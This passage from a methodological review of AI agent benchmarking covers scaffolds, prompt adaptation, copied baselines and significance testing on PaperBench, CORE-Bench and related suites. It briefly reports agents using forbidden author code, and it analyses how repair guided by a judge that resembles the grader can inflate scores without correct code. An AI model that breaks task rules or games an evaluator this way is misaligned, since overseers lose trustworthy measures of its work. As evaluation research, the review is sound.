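The wording of a request can also affect the result. One issue in Zarzycki's set was a feature request phrased as a question. In Codex, gpt-oss replied with advice on using the software and never edited any code, because a reply without a tool call ends the run. SWE-agent adds an explicit instruction to change the repository. The failure came from the combination of the question, the model's interpretation of it and the scaffold's stopping rule, so it would be misleading to attribute it to the prompt alone.

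An agent may also score higher by submitting more work of the same quality. Google's Gemma 4 solved 94 issues in mini-SWE-agent and 49 in SWE-agent, but about a quarter of the changes it submitted were correct in each case. It submitted changes for 345 issues in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 195 in SWE-agent. Similarly, when o1 moved to IterativeAgent on PaperBench, it wrote more code without getting more of it to work.

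Other evidence shows that tuning can tie a model to a scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Tuning the scaffold to the model can have a similar effect. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a program built scaffolds for security tasks. A scaffold built for one model lowered another model's success rate by 12.2 points. Gemma-4-31B gained 24.5 points from a scaffold built for a different model, but 32.2 from one built for it.

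Averaging can hide these interactions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates from many benchmarks that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. The calculation assigns each scaffold one fixed effect for all models, so a scaffold that adds ten points to one model and takes ten from another could have an estimated effect of zero. The result supports paying most attention to the model when choosing an agent, but the scaffold could still affect a comparison between two particular models.

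### Changing one component at a time

Researchers can learn more by keeping one scaffold and changing a single part of it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) comes close to this, comparing two configurations of one scaffold that differed in several parts, on 169 software repair tasks. One configuration kept the full conversation and stopped when the conversation no longer fit in the model's context. The other shortened old tool outputs, corrected some faulty commands and told the model to change its approach when it repeated itself.

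Lewis's changes to the scaffold raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 when the model had room for only 20,480 tokens, but made little difference when it had room for 262,144. A long paper reproduction could also leave the model short of space, so the scaffold could matter there too. But Lewis changed several things together, including a message to the model, so her experiment can't separate the effect of that message from the effect of shortening the conversation.

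*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changed one component at a time in agents that repeatedly improve a solution and receive a score after every attempt. The standard agent drops its oldest attempts when it runs out of space. With a variation called folding, the agent keeps a short summary of every attempt and can reopen the full record. With another, called promotion, it turns useful lessons into standing rules that appear in every later prompt, so this is the closest of the tests to a change of instructions. The table shows the results on ten data science competitions, where 100 is the threshold for a gold medal.

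| Model | Standard version | With folding | With standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| gpt-6-luna | 86.1 | 89.7 | 87.0 |
| gpt-6-sol | 93.2 | 94.7 | 94.3 |

Each comparison changes only one thing, so the table gives separate estimates for the model and the scaffold. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with gpt-6-sol added 22.7 points in the standard version. Folding added between 1.5 and 5.6 points, and the standing rules added between 0.9 and 3.1. Folding helped the strongest model least, though that model had the least room to improve. On a second benchmark, on writing fast code for graphics processors, folding helped gpt-6-luna most, raising its average speedup from 1.46x to 1.74x.

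These results may not carry over to PaperBench, whose agents don't get a score after each attempt. The agents in this experiment also write their own standing rules, so the experiment doesn't test instructions that a researcher writes beforehand.

Even when two agents differ in only one respect, it takes enough runs to tell whether that difference affects the results. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for comparing such agents, which might differ in a tool or the framing of the prompt, on tasks that involve speeding up programs. Of its 48 comparisons, only six showed a significant change in program speed. Most of the others were inconclusive, and only five gave good evidence that the change made no practical difference.

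Identical runs can vary widely. When Budanaz and colleagues ran one model 20 times on the same task with the same settings, its programs ranged from half the speed of the original to 100 times as fast. They estimate that a test with 40 tasks and one run of each could reliably detect a change only if it made the programs at least 1.3 to 2 times as fast.

Kapoor's conjecture about instructions would be easy to test in this way. Researchers could run CORE-Agent with and without the detailed instructions in its prompts, keeping the model, tools and time limits the same. HAL paid between $150 and $170 for each run of Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, so five runs with each version of the prompts would cost about $1,500 to $1,700. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

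## Can scores from different studies on PaperBench Code-Dev be compared?

Scores from different studies on PaperBench Code-Dev usually can't be compared directly. From late 2025 to late 2026, four teams reported averages between 73.5% and 75.1% for their own systems, but they used different models, judges and time limits. Some of the earlier scores they compare their systems with are copied, and a few come from the wrong version of the benchmark. Comparisons are more convincing when a team reran the baseline with the same model. In two such comparisons, the new system led by about 25 points.

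### How the systems work

An agent that reproduces a paper over many hours tends to lose some of its details and to write files that are inconsistent with each other. The specialized systems deal with this mainly by controlling what the model reads before it writes each file.

PaperCoder plans the whole repository before writing it. AutoReproduce, by Zhao and colleagues, adds code from earlier work. An agent picks the three most relevant papers from the reference list, downloads any code they link to, and pairs the useful files with summaries. For the film review paper, the agent might learn from an older project that length is counted in words. The executable knowledge graph in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* similarly gives the agent techniques from related papers, along with code for them.

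*RePro* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) turns the paper being reproduced into a checklist of hundreds of pass-or-fail items. Each item pairs a fact with the part of the experiment it applies to, such as "drop the shortest fifth of the reviews" with "training set only". After a first draft of the code, one agent checks it against every item, another plans the corrections, and a third edits the files.

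*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the limited space in a model's context. The system condenses the paper it is reproducing into a blueprint. After finishing each file, it replaces the file's code in the context with a short summary of what the file does and which functions other files can call. To write the next file, the model reads the blueprint and only the summaries it needs.

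ReproAgent keeps a numbered list of the paper's requirements, called a contract, and assigns each requirement to at least one file. When the model writes a file, it must record which lines meet which requirement, and a reviewer then checks them. A requirement that is in the plan but missing from the code triggers a repair.

*DeepRepro* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes its plan as the repository grows. After each round, the system checks which files exist and which errors have appeared, then chooses the next small group of files to write or repair.

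EvoMaster is a general framework for research agents, but its team used only a minimal agent for PaperBench. The agent works on the same repository in rounds, for up to 24 hours per paper. Between rounds, a program saves a copy and checks whether the repository is complete enough to submit.

### Four scores within two points

The table shows each system's main score over all 20 papers. The scores for PaperCoder and AutoReproduce are the ones Zhou and colleagues list in their comparison.

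| System | Score | Model | Judge | Time per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder | 45.1% | o3-mini-high | – | – |
| AutoReproduce | 49.6% | o3-mini-high | – | – |
| RePro | 62.6% | o3-mini-high | – | – |
| DeepCode | 73.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o3-mini | Nearly 2 hours |
| ReproAgent | 73.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not named | 9.3 hours on average |
| EvoMaster | 74.4% | GPT-5.4, medium effort | Not named | Up to 24 hours |
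| DeepRepro | 75.1% | GPT-5.4, high effort | GPT-4.1-mini | About 1.5 hours |

The last four systems are practically tied. *ReproAgent* presents its 73.7% as the highest score in its comparison, ahead of DeepCode's 73.5%. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each scored higher than the other on ten papers. The 0.2-point difference is far too small to matter, since DeepCode's three runs on a single paper, abbreviated BaM, scored 85.3%, 67.3% and 71.9%.

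The judge could also account for a difference of this size. Song and colleagues normally graded with GPT-4.1-mini but used o3-mini for the three papers on which they compared DeepRepro with human experts. DeepRepro averaged 76.2% on those papers with GPT-4.1-mini and 77.8% with o3-mini. If they graded the same code both times, changing the judge moved the score by 1.6 points, the same as DeepRepro's lead over DeepCode's published score on the full set.

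The averages hide large differences on individual papers. On the paper abbreviated BBOX, for example, EvoMaster scored 55.9% and ReproAgent 86.4%. Comparing systems on only some of the papers can therefore give very different results. Li and colleagues chose five papers for their comparison with commercial coding agents, and Song and colleagues later used the same five. Both teams published their scores for each paper, so all four systems can be compared on that subset.

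| System | Average on the five papers | Average on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ReproAgent | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| EvoMaster | 77.4% | 74.4% |
| DeepCode | 82.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepRepro | 84.2% | 75.1% |

DeepRepro leads ReproAgent by 10 points on the five papers and by 1.4 points on all 20. The five papers suit DeepCode and DeepRepro unusually well, so a lead on this subset is probably larger than it would be on the whole benchmark. Li and colleagues also report an average of 85.4% for DeepCode on the subset, which is higher than the figure in the table. Their figure matches the first of DeepCode's three runs, while the table uses the average of all three.

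### Copied baselines

The next table lists the four teams' main comparisons. AiScientist is the system that Chen and colleagues proposed in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*.

| New system and baseline | Scores | Same model? | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode and PaperCoder | 73.5% and 51.1% | Not stated | Copied |
| DeepCode and Claude Code, five papers | 85.4% and 58.7% | Yes | Rerun |
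| ReproAgent and BasicAgent | 73.7% and 19.8% | No | Copied |
| ReproAgent and DeepCode | 73.7% and 73.5% | Yes | Copied |
| ReproAgent and AiScientist | 39.7% and 30.5% | Yes | Copied |
| DeepRepro and DeepCode | 75.1% and 73.5% | No | Copied |
| DeepRepro and DeepCode, five papers | 84.2% and 82.9% | Not stated | Apparently rerun |
| EvoMaster and Codex | 74.4% and 49.1% | Yes | Rerun |

The size of a claimed gain over PaperCoder can depend heavily on which earlier score a team copies. PaperCoder scores 45.1% in RePro's comparison, which used o3-mini-high, and 51.1% in DeepCode's, which doesn't name the model. Lin and colleagues got 68.2% from PaperCoder with GPT-4.1, or 78.6% with their own additions. DeepCode's own score of 73.5% is 28 points above the lowest of these and five points below the highest. DeepCode used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the PaperCoder scores is known to come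 from that model.

Li and colleagues also report a 70% relative improvement over the best general-purpose agent, IterativeAgent with o1, which scored 43.3%. This compares a model from 2025 with one from 2024. They also tested DeepCode with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three papers, and it scored between 48% and 57%. With the same model, BasicAgent earned 35.4% of the credit for code, averaged over all 20 papers. DeepCode therefore leads BasicAgent by 38 points when DeepCode has the newer model, but by only about 13 to 22 points when both have the older one. The second estimate is rough because it compares results on three papers with an average over 20.

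The comparison with human experts also relies on a copied score. DeepCode averaged 75.9% on three papers for which the best human attempts had scored 72.4%, and Li and colleagues conclude that it surpassed the experts. But the standard error of DeepCode's average was 4.5 points, so its 3.5-point lead is weak evidence for that conclusion.

*ReproAgent*'s main table lists Code-Dev scores of 19.8% for BasicAgent and 16.2% for IterativeAgent, both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are averages from the full benchmark. An appendix to the paper gives the agents' actual code scores, 35.4% and 27.5%. With the correct score for BasicAgent, ReproAgent's lead over it falls from 53.9 points to 38.3, which still includes any effect of ReproAgent using a different model.

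*ReproAgent* tries to remove the effect of the model with a second comparison, in which every system uses Gemini-3-Flash. ReproAgent scored 39.7%, compared with 30.5% for AiScientist and about 20% for BasicAgent and IterativeAgent. However, the three baseline scores come from Chen and colleagues, who ran the full benchmark, so this comparison has the same fault as the first.

There is no reliable way to convert the full scores into code scores. In the first PaperBench experiments, agents' code scores were 1.5 to 2.0 times their full scores. AiScientist's code score would have to be only 1.3 times its full score to equal ReproAgent's 39.7%. The ratio could be lower for AiScientist if it was better at getting its experiments to run, so ReproAgent may still be ahead. But with the model held fixed, the published figures don't establish that ReproAgent improves on AiScientist, and its gains over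 the two simpler agents are probably much smaller than they look.

Some researchers warn readers about copied scores. Song and colleagues reused some scores for the full set because of the cost of evaluation, and describe them as "reference points rather than strict controlled claims". *ReproAgent* similarly warns in its appendix that the copied rows differ in scaffold, model, time and reporting. These warnings are easy to miss. In its abstract, *DeepRepro* states that its system consistently outperforms strong baselines, and *ReproAgent* claims the highest average among systems with the same model.

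Cost is a reasonable excuse for not rerunning the most expensive agents, but not for skipping DeepCode, which cost an average of $8.88 per paper, or about $180 for all 20. Grading the code would add about $200 at PaperBench's original estimate of $10 per paper.

### Rerun baselines

*EvoMaster* has the best-controlled comparison on all 20 papers. It tests EvoMaster, Codex, OpenHands and OpenClaw with the same model (GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort), time limits and judge. EvoMaster led the runner-up, Codex, by 25 points and beat it on 19 of the 20 papers, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenClaw scored lowest, at 33.8%.

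Extra work might explain part of EvoMaster's lead over Codex. EvoMaster spent $9.62 per paper on model use, and Codex spent $2.88. EvoMaster's agent also had to return to its repository for further rounds, whereas Codex may have stopped when it judged the work finished. o1's score for code more than doubled when Starace and colleagues moved it to an agent that couldn't stop early. The EvoMaster team didn't test Codex with the same number of rounds or budget, so part of the lead could come from an instruction to keep going.

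Li and colleagues compared DeepCode with two commercial agents using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the five papers, Claude Code scored 58.7% and Cursor 58.4%, while DeepCode's average over three runs was about 23 points higher. This is good evidence that DeepCode's design helps on these papers, although it does better on them than it usually does.

A rerun baseline's score can be compared with the new system's score in the same study, but not with the same baseline's scores in other studies. Three teams ran Codex on sets of papers that include these five, and each got a different average.

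| Study | Model in Codex | Average on the five papers |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepCode* | GPT-5-Codex, high effort | 40.0% |
| *EvoMaster* | GPT-5.4, medium effort | 53.6% |
| *DeepRepro* | Not named | 61.0% |

A new system that scored 80% on these papers would lead Codex by 40, 26 or 19 points, depending on the study. Codex's scores on individual papers vary even more. On BaM, it scored 19.4% in Li and colleagues' experiment and 83.3% in the EvoMaster team's. On RICE, it scored higher in Li and colleagues' experiment, with 36.5% compared to 14.1%.

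A newer model probably accounts for some of the rise in the average, but the judges, the versions of Codex and the prompts may also differ. None of the three papers includes the full instructions that Codex received, so readers can't check whether one team told it to implement every experiment while another only asked it to reproduce the paper.

IterativeAgent's scores vary for similar reasons. RePro reports a score of 17.3% with o3-mini-high, close to the original 16.4% with o3-mini. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* reports 24.6%, but that counts only the best of three attempts on five papers.

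### Changing only the model or only one component

Experiments within a single study give better evidence about what raises the scores. Three teams kept their system the same and changed only the model it used. EvoMaster, for example, scored 54.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 74.4% with GPT-5.4 and 84.2% with GLM-5.2. That 29-point range is larger than EvoMaster's lead over Codex. However, reasoning effort also differed between these runs. It was set to medium for GPT-5.4 and to the maximum for the other two. The run with GLM-5.2 cost $33.48 per paper.

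ReproAgent gained 34 points when its team replaced Gemini-3-Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In DeepCode, the older DeepSeek-R1 scored about 29% on three papers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 72% and 82%. Changing the model can therefore produce a gap as large as those researchers attribute to their agent designs.

The teams also tested their systems with parts removed. Code from related projects helped weaker models but did little for stronger ones. It raised DeepCode's scores by up to 70% (relative) with Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Li and colleagues saw negligible gains with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In DeepRepro, which used GPT-5.4, it added less than 0.1 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already know the usual ways to implement such methods.

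ReproAgent seems to fit this pattern. With Gemini-3-Flash, removing code from related projects lowered its score from 39.7% to 21.6%, and removing the list of requirements instead lowered it to 25.6%. The complete system did better than both reduced versions on all 20 papers. The team didn't repeat the experiment with Claude, so the two components could matter much less in the Claude version, which scored 73.7%.

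Removing the related code also may not explain the whole 18-point drop. ReproAgent had prepared no related repositories for at least half the papers, yet the score fell on every paper when the team removed this component. The complete system used about 17.5 million tokens and 5.6 hours per paper, compared with 4 million tokens and 1.5 hours for the version without related code. The drop may come largely from the reduced version doing less work. A better control would let that version use as many tokens as the complete system, with the extra tokens going to further checking and repair.

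DeepCode's file summaries produced the largest gain in its own tests. Li and colleagues compared them with a simple version that drops the oldest messages when the context fills up. On three papers, the simple version scored between 33% and 43%, and the version with summaries scored between 70% and 92%. But the simple version was a weak baseline, since Claude Code scored 62.9% and 82.2% on two of those papers with the same model. Most of the gain on those two papers could come from replacing a bad way of handling a long context that ordinary coding agents already avoid.

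Song and colleagues' main idea, planning each round in detail, made a smaller difference. DeepRepro averaged 84.2% on the five papers with detailed plans and 82.1% when it only chose which files to write next. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the code instead of GPT-5.4, the detailed plans raised the average more, from 77.6% to 81.2%. But GPT-5.4 still made the plans, so the larger gain may partly reflect help from the stronger model.

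### Repairing code with a judge like the one that grades it

Several of these systems have a language model review the code and repair whatever it rejects. This can improve the code, but it can also inflate the score if the reviewer and the final judge make the same mistakes. Code-Dev is especially vulnerable to this because it is graded without running the code.

Suppose a first draft gets 50 of 100 required parts right, and the judge accepts all the correct parts and one in five of the wrong ones. The draft scores 60%. Now suppose the system uses the same judge during repair and rewrites each rejected part until the judge accepts it, with an even chance that each rewrite is correct. The final score will be 100%, but about 17 parts will still be wrong. A judge with the same error rate that made its mistakes on different parts would give about 87%. Repair raised the number of correct parts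 from 50 to about 83, but about 13 points of the final score come from using the same judge for repair and scoring.

RePro is close to this situation. Its reviewer finds the code relevant to one checklist item, works out what a correct implementation would look like, compares the two, and passes or fails the item. PaperBench's judge follows nearly the same procedure. RePro's listed model is o3-mini-high, and PaperBench's standard judge also runs on o3-mini, so closely related models would review and grade the code if that judge were used. RePro's checklist comes from the paper and not from the hidden rubric, which limits the overlap. But the checklist and the rubric are both long lists of details from the same paper, and repeated repairs would not correct a misreading that the reviewer and the judge share.

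ReproAgent has a similar reviewer, with up to five rounds of repair for the whole repository. It also takes its requirements from the paper being reproduced. The ReproAgent paper doesn't name the model that graded the final code, so readers can't tell how closely that model is related to the reviewer's.

It is also unclear whether EvoMaster has this problem. The main text of *EvoMaster* lists "judge-guided repair" among the steps in its PaperBench workflow, which could mean that the agent gets feedback on what to fix from a model much like the grader. But according to the supplement, the agent never sees the rubric, and a more mechanical check between rounds covers whether the repository is in a clean state and has enough source files, scripts, tests, settings and non-blank lines of code. The supplement doesn't mention feedback from a judge at that stage, and the paper names neither a repair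 judge nor the model that did the final grading.

If EvoMaster used only the mechanical check, it didn't repair its code with a copy of the grader. The check could still give it an advantage over Codex by sending the agent back to write more code whenever the repository is too small. The judge can mark more requirements as met when there is more code, whether or not the program works.

Running the code gives a system feedback that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. DeepCode runs the code in its last stage, where it mainly fixes misspelled variable names, missing packages and wrong command-line arguments. This stage raised its scores on three papers by only 3.7% to 6.5%. Code-Dev may undervalue such repairs, because its judge doesn't check whether the program starts.

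## When does adapting an author-provided prompt break a comparison?

Adapting a prompt breaks a comparison when the new text changes the task, for example by giving the agent more time or a detail that other agents had to work out. Correcting file paths does not break the comparison. Advice on how to work leaves the task the same but changes the agent, so differences in score no longer reflect the models alone. Small effects of prompt changes are hard to detect, because on a benchmark with 39 tasks chance can easily move a score by around ten points.

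### What PaperBench leaves open

PaperBench allows scaffolds to use different prompts instead of its task instructions. It doesn't limit running time or computing power, but Starace and colleagues encourage researchers to report how much they used.

This freedom suits a benchmark that has to work with any scaffold, but the task instructions contain facts the agent needs. They explain that experiments introduced only in an appendix don't count, and that the benchmark's software deletes any file the agent hasn't committed to its repository. An agent whose prompt omits these facts could spend hours on an experiment that earns no credit, or lose finished work. The instructions also forbid using the authors' code. Some agents did so anyway, and they would probably do so more often if a scaffold left the rule out.

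The original prompt gives reproduce.sh up to seven days to run, but Starace and colleagues capped it at 12 hours in their own experiments. A researcher who corrects the number gives new agents more accurate information than the first ones had. The difference probably didn't matter in 2025, when the scripts finished in minutes, but it could matter for an agent that plans its experiments around the limit.

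### Five kinds of change

Suppose a benchmark uses this instruction for the film review paper:

> Reproduce the paper in /home/paper. Put your code in /home/submission, with a script that runs every experiment, and save the test accuracy in results.csv as a percentage. You have 12 hours.

Two prompts set the same task if they give the agent the same information and resources, and if the same work would earn the same score. The table applies this test to five ways of rewriting the instruction.

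| What changes | New wording | Same task? |
|---|---|---|
| File paths and tool names | "Reproduce the paper in /workspace/input." | Yes, if the paper is there |
| Answer format | "Save the test accuracy in results.json as a fraction." | Yes, if the grader expects a fraction |
| Working style and stopping rules | Adds "Work in small steps, and don't stop until every experiment has run." | Yes, but with a different agent |
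| Time or token budget | "You have 24 hours." | No |
| Information about the task | Adds "Measure the length of reviews in words." | No |

Changes to paths and formats are safe only if someone checks them. Some of GPT-5.4's failures in CORE-Agent came from broken links, which are a path problem. Similarly, if the prompt is changed to ask for a decimal but the grader still checks for a percentage, an agent that correctly writes 0.87 will fail.

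Advice on working style can change the score a lot, as the switch from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent suggests, even though it doesn't change what counts as success. Two agents with different advice can still compete fairly as complete agents, but their scores don't show which model is better or whether a new planning method works.

Siegel and colleagues added advice of this kind when they built CORE-Agent from a general agent called AutoGPT. They had seen AutoGPT install packages one by one as errors appeared, so for the hard level they added a hint to identify and install the required packages before running the code. The hint contains no information about any particular paper, but it came from watching an agent fail on this benchmark.

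A researcher who changes the time budget in the prompt also needs to change the limit in the software. If the new budget is longer but the real limit is still 12 hours, the agent will plan for time it doesn't have.

Added information can be worth more than any advice, as it was when SWE-sweep's prompts included the original bug reports.

The wording alone doesn't always show which kind of change someone has made. *SUPER* (2024) presents a benchmark in which agents set up and run code from research repositories. Some tasks include instructions to load only the first ten examples of a dataset or to train for a single pass. These look like ways to save time, but they also determine the right answer, because a model trained on ten examples will usually score differently from one trained on the full dataset. If a researcher deleted these instructions as unnecessary, an agent that followed the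 remaining prompt correctly would be marked wrong.

*ARE-bench* (2026), which builds tasks from real research sessions, uses a similar classification. Each instruction has sections for background, requirements (where to deliver the work and what it must satisfy), and environment (resources and limits). It has no separate section for working style, which makes sense if such advice belongs to the agent.

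### CORE-Bench in Inspect Evals

A port is a version of a benchmark for different evaluation software. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for the Inspect software, includes a port of Siegel and colleagues' CORE-Bench. The port's documentation lists changes to the agent, the limits and the grading, but none to the wording of the tasks.

The port's default agent is Inspect's basic agent instead of AutoGPT. The port drops the original spending limit of $4 per task and by default stops the agent after 30 messages. The grader is also more lenient. In the original, an agent that copied a question into its report without the final period got no credit for a correct answer. The port ignores such punctuation and rounds answers to the precision of the reference answer. The default difficulty level is easy, so a CORE-Bench score from the default settings is not comparable with the hard-level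 scores discussed earlier.

The documentation reports lower accuracy than the original paper at every level, but gives no figures. It attributes the difference to the basic agent, though the message limit could also contribute. Nadgir and colleagues describe 11 successful runs on the newer CORE-Bench v1.1 in detail, and the shortest took 35 messages, so a limit of 30 would have stopped all of them. However, these runs may be longer than usual because they come from tasks on which scaffolds disagreed, and scaffolds may count messages differently.

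The port also had two faults that its developers corrected in December 2025. The agent's container had no internet access, although hard tasks require the agent to install software. The port also looked in the wrong place for the run scripts it was supposed to delete, so agents on the hard level may have seen commands they should have had to work out. The missing internet access would have lowered scores and the leftover scripts would have raised them, so the overall score could have looked plausible despite both faults.

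### CORE-Bench and SUPER in AstaBench

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's suite of 11 benchmarks, which includes CORE-Bench and SUPER. The suite's main change to CORE-Bench's instructions was to include a standard prompt with every task, covering the general requirements and the report format. The prompt comes from CORE-Bench's code, but the CORE-Bench paper doesn't mention it, so a researcher who rebuilt the benchmark from the paper alone could easily leave it out.

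They also removed the tasks that need a GPU, which cut the hard level from 45 tasks to 37. Seven of the eight removed tasks were in computer science, whose share of the benchmark fell from 40% to 30%. By default, the suite's standard code tool interrupts any step that runs for more than five minutes, while some CORE-Bench programs take up to 45 minutes. An agent can avoid the interruption by running the program in the background, but the original task didn't test that.

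The table compares AstaBench's scores for ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, with the scores that Kapoor and colleagues report for CORE-Agent.

| Model | CORE-Agent, 45 tasks | ReAct in AstaBench, 37 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.3% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 45.9% |
| o3 | 24.4% | 56.8% |

The models rank in the opposite order in AstaBench and the CORE-Agent column. The differences in the CORE-Agent column are at most four tasks and could be due to chance, but o3 solved 14 more tasks than GPT-4.1 in AstaBench.

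Removing eight tasks can't explain o3's improvement. It solved 11 of 45 tasks with CORE-Agent, so even if it had failed all eight removed tasks, it would have scored only 30% on the rest. The removal could explain GPT-4.1's drop only if that model had solved all eight. The agent, its prompts, the tools and the limits must account for most of the difference, but they all changed together.

For testing, the port uses the 45 expert-written tasks from SUPER, which the institute also created. An agent passes only if its answer exactly matches the reference, but the instructions allow it to "make arbitrary assumptions and decisions" where details are missing. To prevent conflicts, SUPER's creators added instructions specifying the decisions made by the experts who had solved the tasks. If they missed one, an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. Deleting that permission might not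 help, since an agent could then stop to ask for the missing detail.

Neither Inspect Evals nor AstaBench seems to include a published test of the same agent on both the original and the port. Without one, there is no good reason to compare scores from the port with scores from the original.

### Should every model get the same prompt?

Identical prompts keep conditions equal and are easy to describe. They also avoid the bias toward particular models that Salunkhe and colleagues wanted to keep out of RECLAIM. Bragg and colleagues similarly argue that when developers have to adapt an agent to each benchmark by hand, their choices bias the results.

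But a shared prompt or scaffold may suit some models better than others. In AstaBench, GPT-5 solved 41.1% of the SUPER tasks with ReAct but only 3.6% with Smolagents Coder, an agent that acts by writing Python code. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, scored 13.1% with ReAct and 16.8% with Smolagents Coder. If Bragg and colleagues had tested every model only with Smolagents Coder, GPT-5 would have looked worse than Haiku. The two agents differ in more than their prompts, so this isn't a test of wording, but it shows that equal conditions can badly understate a model's ability.

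Tuning the prompt for each model gives a better idea of what the model can do. This matters most when a company uses the score to judge whether a model is dangerous, as Starace and colleagues propose for PaperBench. An underestimate could then be worse than an unfair ranking.

Tuning rewards effort, so a team that spends a month on its own system and an afternoon on the baseline will probably win even if its idea is no better. Tuning also fits the agent to the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues call this "benchmark-specific adaptation" and warn that developers can adjust prompts, time limits and package handling after each failure until the agent suits one set of tasks.

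Such adjustments can also become outdated. AstaBench includes Asta Code, which is based on an agent that SUPER's creators designed for their own benchmark. With GPT-4.1, Asta Code scored 16.3% on SUPER and ReAct scored 11.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. With GPT-5, Asta Code scored 13.5% and ReAct scored 41.1%, which is too large a difference to be chance. This shows that an agent designed for a specific benchmark can be a weak baseline for a newer model.

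Tuning a prompt can raise its score even when the prompt gets no better. If a team tries five equally good prompts on the same 39 tasks, and each has an 80% chance of success on every task, the best of the five will score about 87% on average. That is seven points above its true level, because the team picked the luckiest prompt. The effect is smaller if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, but it doesn't disappear unless the team tests the winning prompt on new tasks or runs it again.

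Identical prompts are appropriate for testing how models behave under one set of instructions, and thorough prompt tuning is appropriate for finding out what a model can do. If researchers want to show that a new method beats a baseline, they should give both the same amount of tuning, even if the prompts end up very different.

### How much can 39 tasks show?

CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39 tasks, so each task accounts for 2.6 percentage points of the score. If an agent solves 32 tasks with the original prompt (82.1%) and 36 with an adapted one (92.3%), the ten-point gain amounts to only four tasks.

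Nadgir and colleagues put a 95% Wilson interval around each score. Its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 67.3% to 91.0% for the original prompt and from 79.7% to 97.3% for the adapted one. The intervals overlap a lot, but they don't account for the fact that both prompts were used on the same tasks.

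A paired test uses only the tasks that one prompt solved and the other failed. If the prompts are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Solved only with the adapted prompt | Solved only with the original | Net gain | p-value |
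|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 tasks | 0.13 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 tasks | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 tasks | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 tasks | 0.04 |

The gain of four tasks is not significant whether the prompts disagree on four tasks or 12, but it is much weaker evidence when they disagree on 12. Twelve is a realistic number, because Opus 4.5's results in OpenCode and CORE-Agent differed on 12 tasks. With that many disagreements, one prompt would need a net gain of eight tasks, or 21 points, for the difference to be significant.

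A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two prompts are equivalent. Opus 4.5's scores in those two scaffolds were equal, but with 12 disagreements the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −17 to +17 points. An adapted prompt could match the original's score exactly and still make the task much easier or harder.

Nadgir and colleagues use a different rule to decide whether the leading agents have become indistinguishable. They treat a benchmark with n tasks as if it had √n independent ones, so 39 tasks count as about six. By this rule, an agent that solves all 39 tasks is indistinguishable from one that solves 31, although the paired test gives a p-value of 0.008. Because the rule can miss a difference this large, it is unsuitable for checking whether an adapted prompt has changed the score.

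Repeated runs reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance in each run. If d is the share of tasks whose outcome changes between two identical runs, and r is the number of runs with each prompt, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about:

1.96 × √(d ÷ (n × r))

If a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the 39 tasks, as in Liu and Han's software repair experiments, the margin would be 11 points with one run of each prompt, 5 points with five runs and 2.5 points with 20. Detecting a one-task difference would therefore take about 20 runs of each prompt. At the price HAL paid for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, those 40 runs would cost between $6,000 and $6,800.

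Five runs of each are a reasonable compromise for most purposes. Fewer may be enough for very strong agents, since the most accurate agent in Nadgir and colleagues' repeated runs was also the most consistent. Extra runs only improve the estimate for these 39 tasks, so researchers need more tasks to find out whether the adapted prompt helps with other papers.

### What the logs can reveal

An agent can get the same score with two prompts but fail for different reasons, and researchers may be able to tell from the logs whether an adaptation is responsible. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to identify the main cause of each of 56 failures across four scaffolds. The last column lists suggested checks for when one of these causes becomes more common after researchers adapt a prompt.

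| Cause of failure | Failures | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure or calculation | 18 | Missing information about the task |
| Time ran out during repeated failed fixes | 14 | Advice on when to change approach |
| Agent gave up without an answer | 7 | Stopping rules |
| Required software would not install | 6 | Tools, permissions and internet access |
| Agent relied on an image or the web | 5 | Rules about acceptable evidence |
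| Time ran out while slow programs ran | 3 | Time limits |
| Rounding or answer format | 3 | Answer format |

Fourteen of the 18 wrong measures or calculations occurred in CORE-Agent, and all six software failures occurred in OpenCode. Format and rounding problems were rare only after the team repaired the grading.

Successful attempts need checking too, because an adaptation that accidentally gives away an answer raises the score and so might go unnoticed. For each pass, the team checked whether the agent had reproduced the paper properly and done the right calculation. For every attempt, it checked whether the agent could have read the answer from a file that already existed.

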